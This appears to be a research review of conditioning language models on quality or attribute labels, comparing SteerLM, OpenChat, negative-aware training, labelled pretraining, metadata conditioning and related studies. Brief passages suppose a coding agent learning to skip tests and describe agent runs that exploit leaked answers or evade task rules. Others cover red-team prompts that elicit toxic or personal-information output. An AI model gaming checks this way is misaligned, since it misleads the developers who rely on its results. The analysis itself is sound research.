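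This matters because people often want a setting that goes against the context, such as a formal reply to a slangy question. Castillo and colleagues' result determines the ideal prediction only for combinations of label and context that occur in the data. If no slangy question in the data got a formal reply, two models could have the same perfect training loss and still respond quite differently when asked for one. The company should therefore include formal replies to slangy questions and casual replies to formal ones in its data. Castillo and colleagues went further and spliced unrelated passages together in pretraining, which makes the context less predictive of the text that follows and the label more useful.

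The same reasoning applies within a reply. If it begins "Hey there!", the next words are already likely to be casual, so the label adds little. Most of the training signal for using the label therefore comes from the first few words. This may partly explain why labelling each sentence worked better than labelling whole documents in the pretraining experiments of Korbak, Shi and colleagues, since each new label could add information about the next sentence.

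### Missing settings and noisy labels

If no reply to a prompt has the requested label, P(a | x) is zero and the Bayes target is zero divided by zero, so the formula does not determine what the model will write. A request for quality 9 is risky if the best reply in the data scored 7. A request for humour 9 and toxicity 0 is more promising if the data contain funny replies and harmless replies but none that are both, because the model has been trained on examples of each. Properties that usually occur together may still be difficult to separate.

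There is some reason to think a model can handle combinations of labels that it didn't see in training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), which proposes using written feedback as the condition, draws an analogy with image generators, which can combine elements of different captions into pictures that no single training caption described. The Bayes formula doesn't guarantee that language models will do the same with labels.

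Random label noise has a more predictable effect, moving the output back towards the unlabelled mix. Suppose that one label in five is wrong at random. The vague, brief and full answers then have a 26%, 50% and 74% chance of being labelled good, and conditioning on "good" produces them with probabilities 0.41, 0.39 and 0.19. The share that a rater would really call good falls from 54% to 41%. Guidance with γ = 2 brings the share back up to 53%, but guidance would make a systematic error worse. For example, if raters tended to approve of long answers regardless of content, stronger guidance would give longer answers.

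The HelpSteer2 data show how noisy human labels can be. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For helpfulness, agreement was 0.47 in the first round. It rose to 0.79 after they clarified the instructions, used at least three raters per response and discarded about half of all the ratings. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43. Part of the improvement comes from removing responses that raters disagreed about, so the remaining data are cleaner but less informative about difficult cases.

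### Outcomes that depended on luck

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 5, or a gamble that gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The data contain both actions equally often. Every record with a reward of 10 comes from the gamble, so an agent asked for 10 always gambles. Its average reward is 1, compared with 3 for choosing at random and 5 for always taking the safe action.

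This doesn't contradict Russo's proof that conditioning never lowers the success rate. If success means getting 10, the success rate rises from 5% to 10%. But the developer wants a high average payoff, which the label doesn't measure. Russo similarly warns that the common practice of counting every return above a threshold as a success can make the improvement larger, but can also move the agent away from the real objective. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, likewise found that training agents to imitate whatever led to a given outcome doesn't always improve them, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

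Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove exactly when the problem arises. Their theorem assumes that the requested outcome occurs in the data and that the model has learned the correct frequencies. Under these assumptions, the agent can reliably achieve the outcome if and only if knowing the outcome would not change the odds of what the environment does next, given everything that has happened so far. The gamble does not meet this condition, because knowing that the payoff was 10 raises the chance of a win from 10% to 100%. More data would not help, because the model has already learned the correct frequencies.

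Their remedy is to train a network to group the recorded attempts in a way that reveals nothing about chance events, and then label each attempt with its group's average payoff. In the example, every gamble would get the label 1 and every safe act the label 5, so asking for the highest label would select the safe act. In their own gambling task, where the best possible average is 1, an agent conditioned on actual payoffs averaged −0.02 and one conditioned on group averages reached 1.00. Conditioning on group averages also raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

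A simpler remedy is to keep each record with a probability proportional to its payoff, so that a 10 always stays, a 5 stays half the time and a 0 never stays. The remaining records contain five safe acts for every gamble, and imitating them gives an average payoff of 4.33. For a single decision, this matches the update that Brun and Sun study. Because the update uses average payoffs, repeating it leads to the safe act.

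Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out conditions under which asking for a high return works. The return is the total reward over a task of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. They assume unlimited data and a perfectly expressive model, and require that:

- the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting point;
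- each action has a fixed result, except with probability at most ε;
- the request goes down by the amount of reward already received as the task proceeds.

The agent's average return then falls short of the request by at most ε × (1/α + 2) × H². If nothing is random, ε is zero and the average return meets the request. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the possible shortfall is 0.12 for a single step. For ten steps it is 12, which is more than the highest possible return of 10, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

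Sometimes no request will reliably produce the best action. In one of their examples, adapted here with round numbers, a good action works 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, and a bad one works 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Both produce the same number of successes, so an agent asked for success chooses each half of the time. Guidance with γ = 2 would help here, because the agent would then choose the good action 90% of the time. It would not help with the gamble, because exaggerating a request for 10 would make the agent favour the gamble even more.

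### Single replies and longer tasks

The environment is deterministic when a model writes a single reply. As Russo notes, the model's "actions" are tokens, and each one is added to the text. If a program computes the label from the finished text, as with a toxicity classifier or a Python style checker, the same text always gets the same label. The conditions of both theorems then hold for any label that occurs in the data, and a perfectly trained model asked for toxicity 0 would always produce text that the classifier scores as 0. In practice, failures will come from limited data, limited model capacity and classifier mistakes.

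Human ratings reintroduce chance, because the label depends on which rater scores the reply. Suppose one rater in ten would give a reply a 9 and the rest would give it a 0, while every rater would give another reply a 5. A model asked for a 9 will choose the divisive reply, just as the agent chose the gamble. Averaging several ratings before writing the label solves this, and is essentially the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose for agents. SteerLM's predicted scores have a similar averaging effect.

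A conversation is less predictable because the user's next message is part of the environment. Paster and colleagues give conversation as an example of a task with chance events. If a label records whether the user was satisfied at the end, some conversations labelled satisfied will have gone well because the user was patient. A model that imitates them may act as though every user will be patient. Labels for individual replies, such as those in SteerLM, mostly avoid this problem because a rater can judge a reply without knowing what the user said next.

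The problem is most serious for agents that use tools over many steps. A coding agent, for example, might be trained on records labelled by whether it finished the task quickly and correctly. Some of the fastest successes will be runs in which the agent skipped the tests and the code happened to be right. Asking for fast success would then make the agent more likely to skip the tests. A label such as "ran the tests" is safer because it describes what the agent did, though it can still carry information about luck if the agent tended to run tests only after something had gone wrong.

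Longer tasks also need much more data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an environment without randomness in which the agent makes the right first move only if the developer asks for a return above H ÷ 2, where H is the number of steps. Each attempt in the data has at most a 1 in 10^(H/2) chance of reaching such a return, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. They also show that return-conditioned training cannot, in general, combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of each step can do this, because they need examples of the individual steps and not of a complete successful attempt.

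## Fine-tuning experiments with and without the label

In theory, labels help most when the training data mix clearly better and clearly worse replies. The direct test is to fine-tune the same pretrained model twice on the same replies, once with labels and once without. A third model, trained only on the better replies, is a useful comparison because discarding the worse replies is simpler than labelling them.

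With unlimited data, labelling replies would have no advantage over discarding the worse ones. A model trained on labelled replies and asked for good ones would learn how often each good reply occurs, and so would a model trained only on good replies. The worse replies can help only by teaching something they share with good replies, such as how to hold a conversation or set out a calculation. This should matter most when good replies are scarce.

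Unlabelled training is also fairly easy to improve on, because the model imitates good and bad replies alike. Preference-based training might improve on it by just as much. Such a gain does not prove fine control either, since a model that only learned to separate good replies from bad ones would show the same gain.

### SteerLM

The full SteerLM recipe has four steps: training an attribute prediction model, labelling the conversations with it, fine-tuning on the labelled replies, and training again on the model's own high-quality samples. To find out what each part adds, Dong and colleagues started with plain fine-tuning of a 43-billion-parameter model on the Open Assistant conversations and changed one thing at a time. They tested each version on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. GPT-4 read the model's answer alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5 and scored each from 1 to 10. The published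 result is the model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's. The table also gives the average score per prompt, calculated from the published totals.

| Version | Model's average | ChatGPT 3.5's average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 6.61 | 8.29 | 79.7 |
| Human labels | 7.74 | 8.05 | 96.2 |
| Human labels, only the 3,400 top-rated examples | 7.93 | 8.08 | 98.1 |
| Predicted labels | 8.12 | 7.91 | 102.7 |
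| More conversations, mostly Anthropic's | 8.08 | 7.79 | 103.7 |
| Retraining on its own samples (full recipe) | 8.20 | 7.87 | 104.2 |

These scores are outdated because far stronger models have replaced both ChatGPT 3.5 and the GPT-4 judge. The differences between versions are still informative, and the largest by far came from adding human labels.

The percentages slightly exaggerate the progress, since ChatGPT 3.5's average fell as its competitor improved, presumably because GPT-4 marks two answers relative to each other. The extra conversations lowered the model's own average from 8.12 to 8.08, and the percentage rose only because ChatGPT 3.5's average fell further. The last step added half a percentage point. NVIDIA dropped that step when it applied the method to Llama 2 for *HelpSteer* because the gain was so small.

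In the third row, training on only the 3,400 top-rated examples worked slightly better than training on all 48,800 conversations with human labels, so the worse replies seem to have contributed nothing in that comparison. Dong and colleagues did not report plain fine-tuning on the same 3,400 examples, which would show whether the labels were needed.

The nearest substitute is Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model that other researchers fine-tuned without labels on the top-rated Open Assistant replies. It scored 102.4%, compared with 104.2% for the full SteerLM recipe. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to SteerLM's use of the whole data set, and found SteerLM ahead at every comparable model size. However, the Guanaco and SteerLM models started from different pretrained models, so the labels may not explain the difference.

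Length may also explain SteerLM's high scores. Its answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. Twelve human volunteers also preferred SteerLM, but by a smaller margin. On the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, it led its closest competitor by 59 points with the volunteers as judges and by 74 with GPT-4. Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's bias was slight. But the volunteers compared only finished systems, so their judgements cannot show how much of the increase from 79.7% to 96.2% came from longer answers.

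*HelpSteer* gives better evidence on this point. The NVIDIA team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the Open Assistant conversations with and without labels, for the same number of steps. Labels raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10, from 6.29 to 7.54. They also almost doubled the average answer length, from 604 to 1,193 characters, partly because the team set verbosity to its maximum score. A version trained without the verbosity label still averaged 1,022 characters per answer and scored 7.07.

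The labelled model also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, raising the score from 0.493 to 0.561. NVIDIA used a version of the test that measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers among several options. The model doesn't write anything, so it can't score higher by giving longer answers. The gain is modest, but it is good evidence that the labels did more than make answers longer.

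The labelled model had more information to learn from, because its labels came from a predictor trained partly on 37,000 new human ratings that the unlabelled model never used. With only the labels that originated in Open Assistant, such as quality and humour, the MT-Bench score rose only about half as much, to 6.90.

The team also removed the five HelpSteer labels one at a time, and the score fell to between 6.92 and 7.17 in every case. Removing correctness alone lowered it almost as much as removing all five. This is surprising because the helpfulness label carries much of the same information (their correlation is 0.85), so some of these differences are probably noise between training runs.

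### OpenChat

OpenChat's labels are much cruder, since each one records only whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote a conversation. Wang and colleagues combine the label with a weight in the loss, which they derive from reinforcement learning. Let c be the source of a conversation. They set the reward r(c) to 1 for GPT-4 and to a smaller number for GPT-3.5, and look for the model π that maximises

average r(c) − β × KL(π, π_c)

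where π_c is the reference model, which here means the distribution of replies from source c in the data. As in other KL-penalised training, the ideal result is

π*(reply | prompt, c) = π_c(reply | prompt, c) × exp(r(c) ÷ β) ÷ Z

To train a network towards this target, they minimise the KL divergence from π* to the network. That amounts to raising the network's log-probability on replies drawn from π*. They have no such replies, but π* is a reweighted version of the data, so they use the data and multiply each example by its weight:

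loss = − average of exp(r(c) ÷ β) × log p(reply | prompt, c)

This final step leaves out Z. Including it would cancel the weight exactly, because the reward is constant within each source. The weights of 1 and 0.1 are therefore a practical choice and do not follow from the derivation.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 6,000 GPT-4 conversations and 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations, then removed the labels and the weights in turn. The scores are win rates judged by language models, with ties counting as half a win. The opponent is text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model) on AlpacaEval and GPT-3.5 on the other two benchmarks.

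| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, labels and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| All data, labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| All data, weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| All data, neither | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4 data only, plain | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5 data only, plain | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

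The first four rows cover every combination of labels and weights, so they separate the two effects well. Labels add 21.3 points without weights and 16.8 with them, while weights add only 7.8 points without labels and 3.3 with them. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a label that records only the source.

The row for GPT-4 data alone provides the comparison that SteerLM lacks. The full method beats it by 12.8 points on average, so the model learned something useful from the weaker conversations. But nearly all of the gain comes from MT-bench, where the score rises from 33.4 to 57.5. On Vicuna-bench, the difference is only 0.6 points, equivalent to a single tie in 80 questions. MT-bench includes a follow-up to each question, so the extra 64,000 conversations may have helped mainly by giving the model more practice with longer exchanges.

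GPT-4 also judged answers from models trained to imitate GPT-4, which could favour the labelled versions. Wang and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges, and the finished OpenChat model still came first among the 13-billion-parameter models. That check did not include the versions in the table.

When Wang and colleagues ran the finished model with the GPT-3.5 tag instead of the GPT-4 tag, its performance dropped substantially. This is the clearest evidence that the model uses its label, because the weights and the questions stayed the same. It shows that the label can switch the model between two levels of quality, but not whether finer settings would work.

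They also tried removing up to 40% of the data from either source, which reduced performance only modestly. Removing GPT-4 conversations reduced it more than removing GPT-3.5 ones, even though there were far fewer of them. Mediocre data therefore can't fully replace good data, even though labels let the model benefit from it.

### Failed attempts by agents

Agents that use tools produce many failed attempts, which developers have usually thrown away. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from OpenChat's, labelled them instead in *Learning From Failure*. They had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 school maths problems three times each with a calculator. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, and the team added a sentence to the problem asking for a solution that answers it "correctly" or "incorrectly", depending on the result. They call this negative-aware training.

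They then fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models in three ways and tested them on four sets of maths problems. They always asked the labelled models for a correct solution. The training runs that included failures used 10,000 of them. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model and number of correct attempts | Correct attempts only | Failures added, no label | Failures added, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
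| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

In the first row, most of the benefit comes from the failures themselves rather than the label. A failed attempt often contains much sound reasoning before the mistake, so it can still be worth imitating when the model has few correct examples. With more correct attempts and a larger model, unlabelled failures instead cause a loss of 1.7 points, which the label turns into a gain of 0.5. The label adds between 1.2 and 2.5 points in all four rows.

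Results on other tasks were similar. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the 7B model's accuracy was 55.4% when fine-tuned on correct attempts only, 62.4% with unlabelled failures and 65.8% with labelled ones. On HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several web searches, the figures were 27.4%, 28.0% and 28.8%. Splitting the failures into nearly right and badly wrong, with a different label for each, raised the last figure to 29.8%, which suggests that more detailed labels help a little.

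The label did not fully separate good behaviour from bad. In the first row's setting, a model trained on correct attempts made mistakes in 3.6% of its tool calls. Adding unlabelled failures raised this to 10.5%, and labelling them lowered it only to 7.9%. A model that followed the label perfectly would have stayed close to 3.6%, so some of the faulty behaviour remained even with the label set to "correct".

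Failures from a weaker model did more harm. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a fine-tuned 7B model, accuracy was lower than with correct attempts alone, at 52.7% versus 55.9% with 2,000 correct attempts and 58.0% versus 64.2% with 5,000. They did not test the same failures without labels, so it is unclear whether the labels reduced the damage. Either way, developers can't assume that labeling poor data makes it safe to train on.

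The wording of the label made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 63.6% with "correct" and "incorrect", 63.3% with the two words swapped and 64.0% with two random strings. This supports the idea that a control token gets its meaning from the training examples. The 0.7-point spread also gives a sense of the noise in these results. The scores suggest that these runs used the smaller model with 2,000 correct attempts. If so, the unlabelled model's 63.4% falls within the range of the labelled ones, and the label's benefit in that setting may be close to zero.

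Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained the 7B model again with different training settings for *NAT*, a later version of the study. Average maths accuracy was 51.0% with correct attempts only, 54.9% with unlabelled failures and 55.9% with labelled ones, so the failures again contributed more than the label. The paper also explains that failures are worth using because collecting more correct examples soon becomes inefficient. Second and third rounds of attempts at the HotpotQA questions added only 330 and 170 new successes to the 1,620 from the first.

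Recent work on agents has looked for other ways to use failed attempts. Ding (2026) writes in *AgentHER* that training pipelines still routinely discard them. Ding's method uses a language model to find a goal that the failed attempt did achieve, then rewrites the instruction to ask for that goal. This is hindsight labelling with the task itself as the label. Human raters judged about 97% of the new instructions accurate on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. Processing 3,000 attempts cost $2.98.

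*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes training data for agents that work in a computer terminal, where success is a poor measure of an example's value. Some successful attempts rely on leaked answers or get around the rules of the task, while some failures contain careful diagnosis and recovery from mistakes. The developers therefore filter the data with a model that judges how the agent worked without seeing whether the attempt succeeded. A label for success would have taught a model to imitate the use of leaked answers along with the honest solutions.

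### Tests on newer models

The most relevant recent test on language models, *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller gains than the 2023 experiments. It used a language model to rate training texts on five levels from low to high, and for fine-tuning it put the rating in the system message at the start of each conversation. Adding the ratings raised a 7.5-billion-parameter model's average score over a range of tests from 36.5 to 37.7 on one data set, from 49.2 to 50.0 on another and from 43.7 to 45.4 on a third. The model trained without ratings could use the same quality prompts at test time, so the gains don't come just from asking for high quality.

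Even these gains may not come from labels in fine-tuning, because the two models already differed when it began. The labelled model had trained on labelled text in the stage before, while the comparison model had trained on the same text without labels. The experiment therefore measures the effect of using labels in both stages.

Cui and colleagues think the gains are small because modern fine-tuning data are already carefully selected, so the examples differ less in quality and there is less for a label to record. On a heavily filtered collection of reasoning examples, labels raised maths scores by 1.5 points but lowered coding scores by 0.9. This fits Russo's result that conditioning improves a model in proportion to how much the options vary in quality. It also suggests that the large gains of SteerLM and OpenChat depended on data that developers today would probably filter before training.

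*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* uses a full written critique as the label, rather than just a level of quality. The critique goes before the prompt and might say that an answer is correct but repetitive. At test time, the user supplies the kind of praise that an ideal answer would receive. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat fine-tuning on only the better responses. Filtering requires someone to decide whether a correct but repetitive answer counts as good, and a written label avoids that decision.

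Robotics researchers have run some of the most careful recent comparisons, using language models adapted to read camera images and control a robot. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a robot model trained on both its successes and its failures. The label is based on a second network's estimate of how much each action improved the robot's prospects. This reduces the effect of luck, because a good action can get a good label even in an attempt that later failed.

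*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, used a simpler label that marked every moment of a successful attempt as positive and every moment of a failed one as negative. The researchers added the robot's own attempts to a set of demonstrations. Three versions of the labelled method did no better than training on the demonstrations alone, even though the model responded to its label, succeeding 30% of the time with the positive label and 24% with the negative one.

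The benefit also depends on the model. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares quality labels with plain imitation, weighting and filtering in three robot models, with the labels present in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Labels improved the average success rate of all three models over plain imitation, by a relative 1%, 8% and 74%. For the model with the 8% gain, filtering out the worse examples beat labelling them in all four settings compared.

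## Labels from pretraining onwards compared with labels added in fine-tuning

By the time a developer fine-tunes a model on labelled replies, the model has usually been trained on hundreds of billions of unlabelled tokens. It has learned to predict what comes next from the surrounding text, so it may follow the rest of the prompt rather than a new control token when the two conflict. But a pretrained model can already write both politely and rudely, so fine-tuning only has to teach it which style each label selects, which may not take many examples.

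### Labelling text as good or bad during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues tested the timing of labels directly by training small models from scratch. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for a model that small. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information and to write Python that follows the official style guide. The first two used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

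They compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the automatic scores:

- Conditional training puts a good or bad token before each sentence or line.
- Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the others to make up the difference.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- Reward-weighted regression gives better segments more weight in the loss, using the same exponential formula as OpenChat.
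- Advantage-weighted regression also uses weights, but bases them on how far a segment's score exceeds the score the model predicted.

Each finished model wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and the classifier that had labelled the training data rated their toxicity. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. It was still falling when training ended. Because the same classifier was used for both steps, the result shows that the model learned what this classifier rates as toxic. Toxic text that the classifier misses would not raise either average.

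The labels did little harm to general ability on ordinary text. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the model with toxicity labels averaged 71.4 and the model with labels for personal information averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model. Filtering was the strongest alternative, but on personal information and code it moved the model's predictions furthest from GPT-3's, and this distance served as the measure of general ability. The two weighting methods reduced unwanted content only slightly. Unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity and poorly for the other two tasks.

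The results for code were weaker. Filtering produced fewer style violations than labels did. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the models trained with scores generally solved fewer problems than the ordinary model. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, only filtering caught up. Filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat labels there. Good style doesn't make a program work, so the labels may have used some of a very small model's capacity on a distinction that didn't help it solve problems.

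### Introducing the same labels late

For the comparison with fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues took the ordinary model after half or nine-tenths of its training and used labelled text for the rest. These models read the same text as the others, in the same order. Neither late start matched labelling throughout on any of the three tasks. The scores for personal information were:

| Labelled part of training | Labelled tokens | Items of personal information per character |
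|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | about 300 million | 0.0023 |

The paper's text gives the last run as 3.3 billion tokens, and Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the study, repeats the number. It must be a mistake, because 3.3 billion is the whole training budget. The set-up description gives 300 million, and the charts show 330 million.

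The scores correspond to about one detected item per 770, 560 and 430 characters. The paper describes labelling throughout as two to three times more effective than the shortest run, but these figures give a ratio of only 1.8. The detector also counts any name of a person, place or organisation, so many of the items may be harmless.

Starting later also means training on less labelled text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Korbak and colleagues attribute the result to the amount of feedback the model receives during training. If they are right, a longer fine-tuning run would narrow the gap. The shortest run was probably also held back because the model spent about a third of it recovering from the addition of new control tokens.

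Fine-tuning in practice is usually much shorter than even this run. Korbak and colleagues cite cases that used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget, so labels added in ordinary fine-tuning could perform even worse compared with labels used from the start of pretraining. But the models in those cases were much larger, and may need fewer examples to learn what a label means.

Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left those runs out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that, in small models, labelling from pretraining onwards works better than adding labels in fine-tuning. It does not show that early labelling works better than preference-based training as developers normally do it.

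### Prompts that try to defeat the good token

Generating text without a prompt is an easy test of the label, since no prompt pushes the model towards unwanted content. Korbak and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT to write prompts intended to draw out such content. Over ten rounds, they gave it examples of the most successful prompts and had it write similar ones. They put a good token before every prompt.

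On toxicity and personal information, the average score after ten rounds of attacks was up to ten times lower with conditional training than with ordinary pretraining. Models trained with labels from the start also resisted the attacks better than models given labels only in fine-tuning. On personal information, a model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a model labelled late reached after one. However, the attacks kept improving against every method, and the scores were still rising in the last round.

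The results for the most successful single prompts are less favourable to the conditional model. On toxicity, the worst prompt for the ordinary model produced replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the model with unlikelihood training. On personal information, the worst prompt scored 0.036 against the ordinary model and 0.058 against the conditional one. That prompt already contained a list of email addresses, which the model presumably continued. A single extreme value is noisy, but it suggests that a label can lower the average without protecting against a prompt that makes the unwanted text very predictable.

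### Web addresses as labels

Most web documents already come with a label, their address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". The loss covers only the document, so the model does not learn to write addresses.

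A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% over ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data. One point is a small difference, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. But they found gains at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with three collections of web text.

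One of those collections was already heavily filtered for quality, and Cui and colleagues blamed that kind of filtering for their small gains. But a web address also carries information about subject and style, and much of that variation remains after quality filtering.

The addresses also gave some control over the output. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. Adding these to the prompts raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model gained 0.1 points. The effect was larger when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a real trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

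By then the model had trained on 16 billion tokens without addresses, so it retained what it had learned about them through a fairly long stretch of ordinary training. Putting Wikipedia's address at the start also made its otherwise unprompted text several times less toxic. The ordinary model's text became less toxic too, but by a smaller amount. Its training documents presumably contained web addresses, so some of this control doesn't require labels.

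Gao and colleagues changed the labels to find out why they help. Replacing every address with a random string gave the same average, 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%, although producing them took about as much computation as the pretraining. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", lost about half of the gain, and labelling only the most common sites also worked less well. The benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together, and very broad groups are not enough. Random strings would have a drawback in use, because an invented address can steer a model only if the model has learned something from the words in real addresses.

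Without the unlabelled text at the end, a model that saw addresses throughout pretraining averaged only 50.3% when used without addresses. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents from the start raised the average to 56.4%, nearly as good as leaving the unlabelled documents to the end.

Gao and colleagues did not study what happens when a developer later turns such a model into an assistant. They showed that the effects of early labels persist through further pretraining, but instruction tuning is a much more deliberate change to a model's behaviour.

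### Tags on harmful passages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) inserts a harmfulness tag into the pretraining text to mark passages that may be unsafe, and the model learns to predict the tag along with the rest of the text. During generation, a search procedure favours continuations after which the model gives the tag a low probability. This steers the output away from harmful text without anyone having to supply a control token.

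Maini and colleagues used the tag as one of several safety measures for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also filtered the pretraining data with a safety classifier, rewrote harmful web pages with explanations of the dangers, and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. Together these measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering scores on standard benchmarks, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The tag's share of the reduction can't be determined from this overall result.

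Maini and colleagues report that when a model learns the link between a tag and harmful content only in fine-tuning, the link fails after further fine-tuning on harmless data. This matters to anyone who releases a model's weights, since users often fine-tune such models for their own purposes and could undo the developer's labelling without intending to.

### A separate channel for the labels

Korbak and colleagues had to decide before pretraining that toxicity was worth labelling. A developer who later wants to control something else has to repeat pretraining, the expensive part of training. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a much larger set of labels, and they also kept the labels out of the text. Their main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters.

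The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can describe in words. Castillo and colleagues ran their training text through Google's Gemma 3 4B and recorded which of 65,536 features were active in each passage of about 256 tokens. They discarded features that were hard to interpret, merged similar ones and kept a selection that covered the text well, leaving 844 labels. For each passage, the model receives a random number of labels for features that are present and others for features that are absent, up to 48 of each.

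A second network, the encoder, processes these labels. The decoder, which generates the text, can use the encoder's output at every layer but cannot change it. A user's message goes only to the decoder, so it can't change how the labels are encoded.

During normal use, the model predicts the 844 labels for the next passage from the text so far and then writes according to them. To steer it, software shifts the predicted labels towards those of a requested theme, such as rental services. At full strength, only the requested theme determines the labels. The software can work out a theme's labels from 144 example texts, half with the theme and half without, or from a one-sentence description.

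Castillo and colleagues pretrained Mancelle-3B on 54 billion tokens of educational web text, repeated to give about 500 billion training tokens. The text included the spliced passages described in the discussion of theory. In a smaller model, splicing raised measured steering by 12% at full strength with no loss of fluency, which supports the information argument. They then fine-tuned Mancelle-3B on about 1.25 million conversations. In 29% of these, the reply follows a randomly chosen theme, so the model trained with labels in both stages.

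### How strongly the labels steer without an attacker

The closest comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size pretrained on 300 billion unlabelled tokens. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same ordinary conversations, then made two versions by training it further on the themed replies. One version takes a written instruction that names the theme, and the other takes a SteerLM-style list of up to four of Mancelle's labels, each with a level.

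A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the requested theme and, separately, on fluency. The test used 100 themes that had not appeared in training, with ten unrelated questions for each.

| Model and form of the setting | Theme | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, instruction, no training on themed replies | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, instruction, after training on themed replies | 1.61 | 1.08 |
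| Pythia, SteerLM-style list, after training on themed replies | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Mancelle-3B, labels from example texts | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, labels from a description | 1.14 | 0.93 |

Instructions had the strongest steering effect, and nearly all of it came from fine-tuning. Castillo and colleagues point out that the test favours the version of Pythia trained with instructions, because those instructions had the same form in training and in the test. Mancelle-3B learned from labels extracted from the finished reply, but in the test its labels had to come from examples or a description of the theme.

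The SteerLM-style list is a fairer comparison for Mancelle-3B with a description, since both have to translate one sentence into the same set of labels. Their scores are almost identical, so labels added in fine-tuning steered about as well as labels present from the start of pretraining.

These scores are rough. Human raters gave the same theme score as the judge 60% of the time and agreed with each other 54% of the time. Averaging over many replies removes some of the noise, but differences of a few hundredths mean little.

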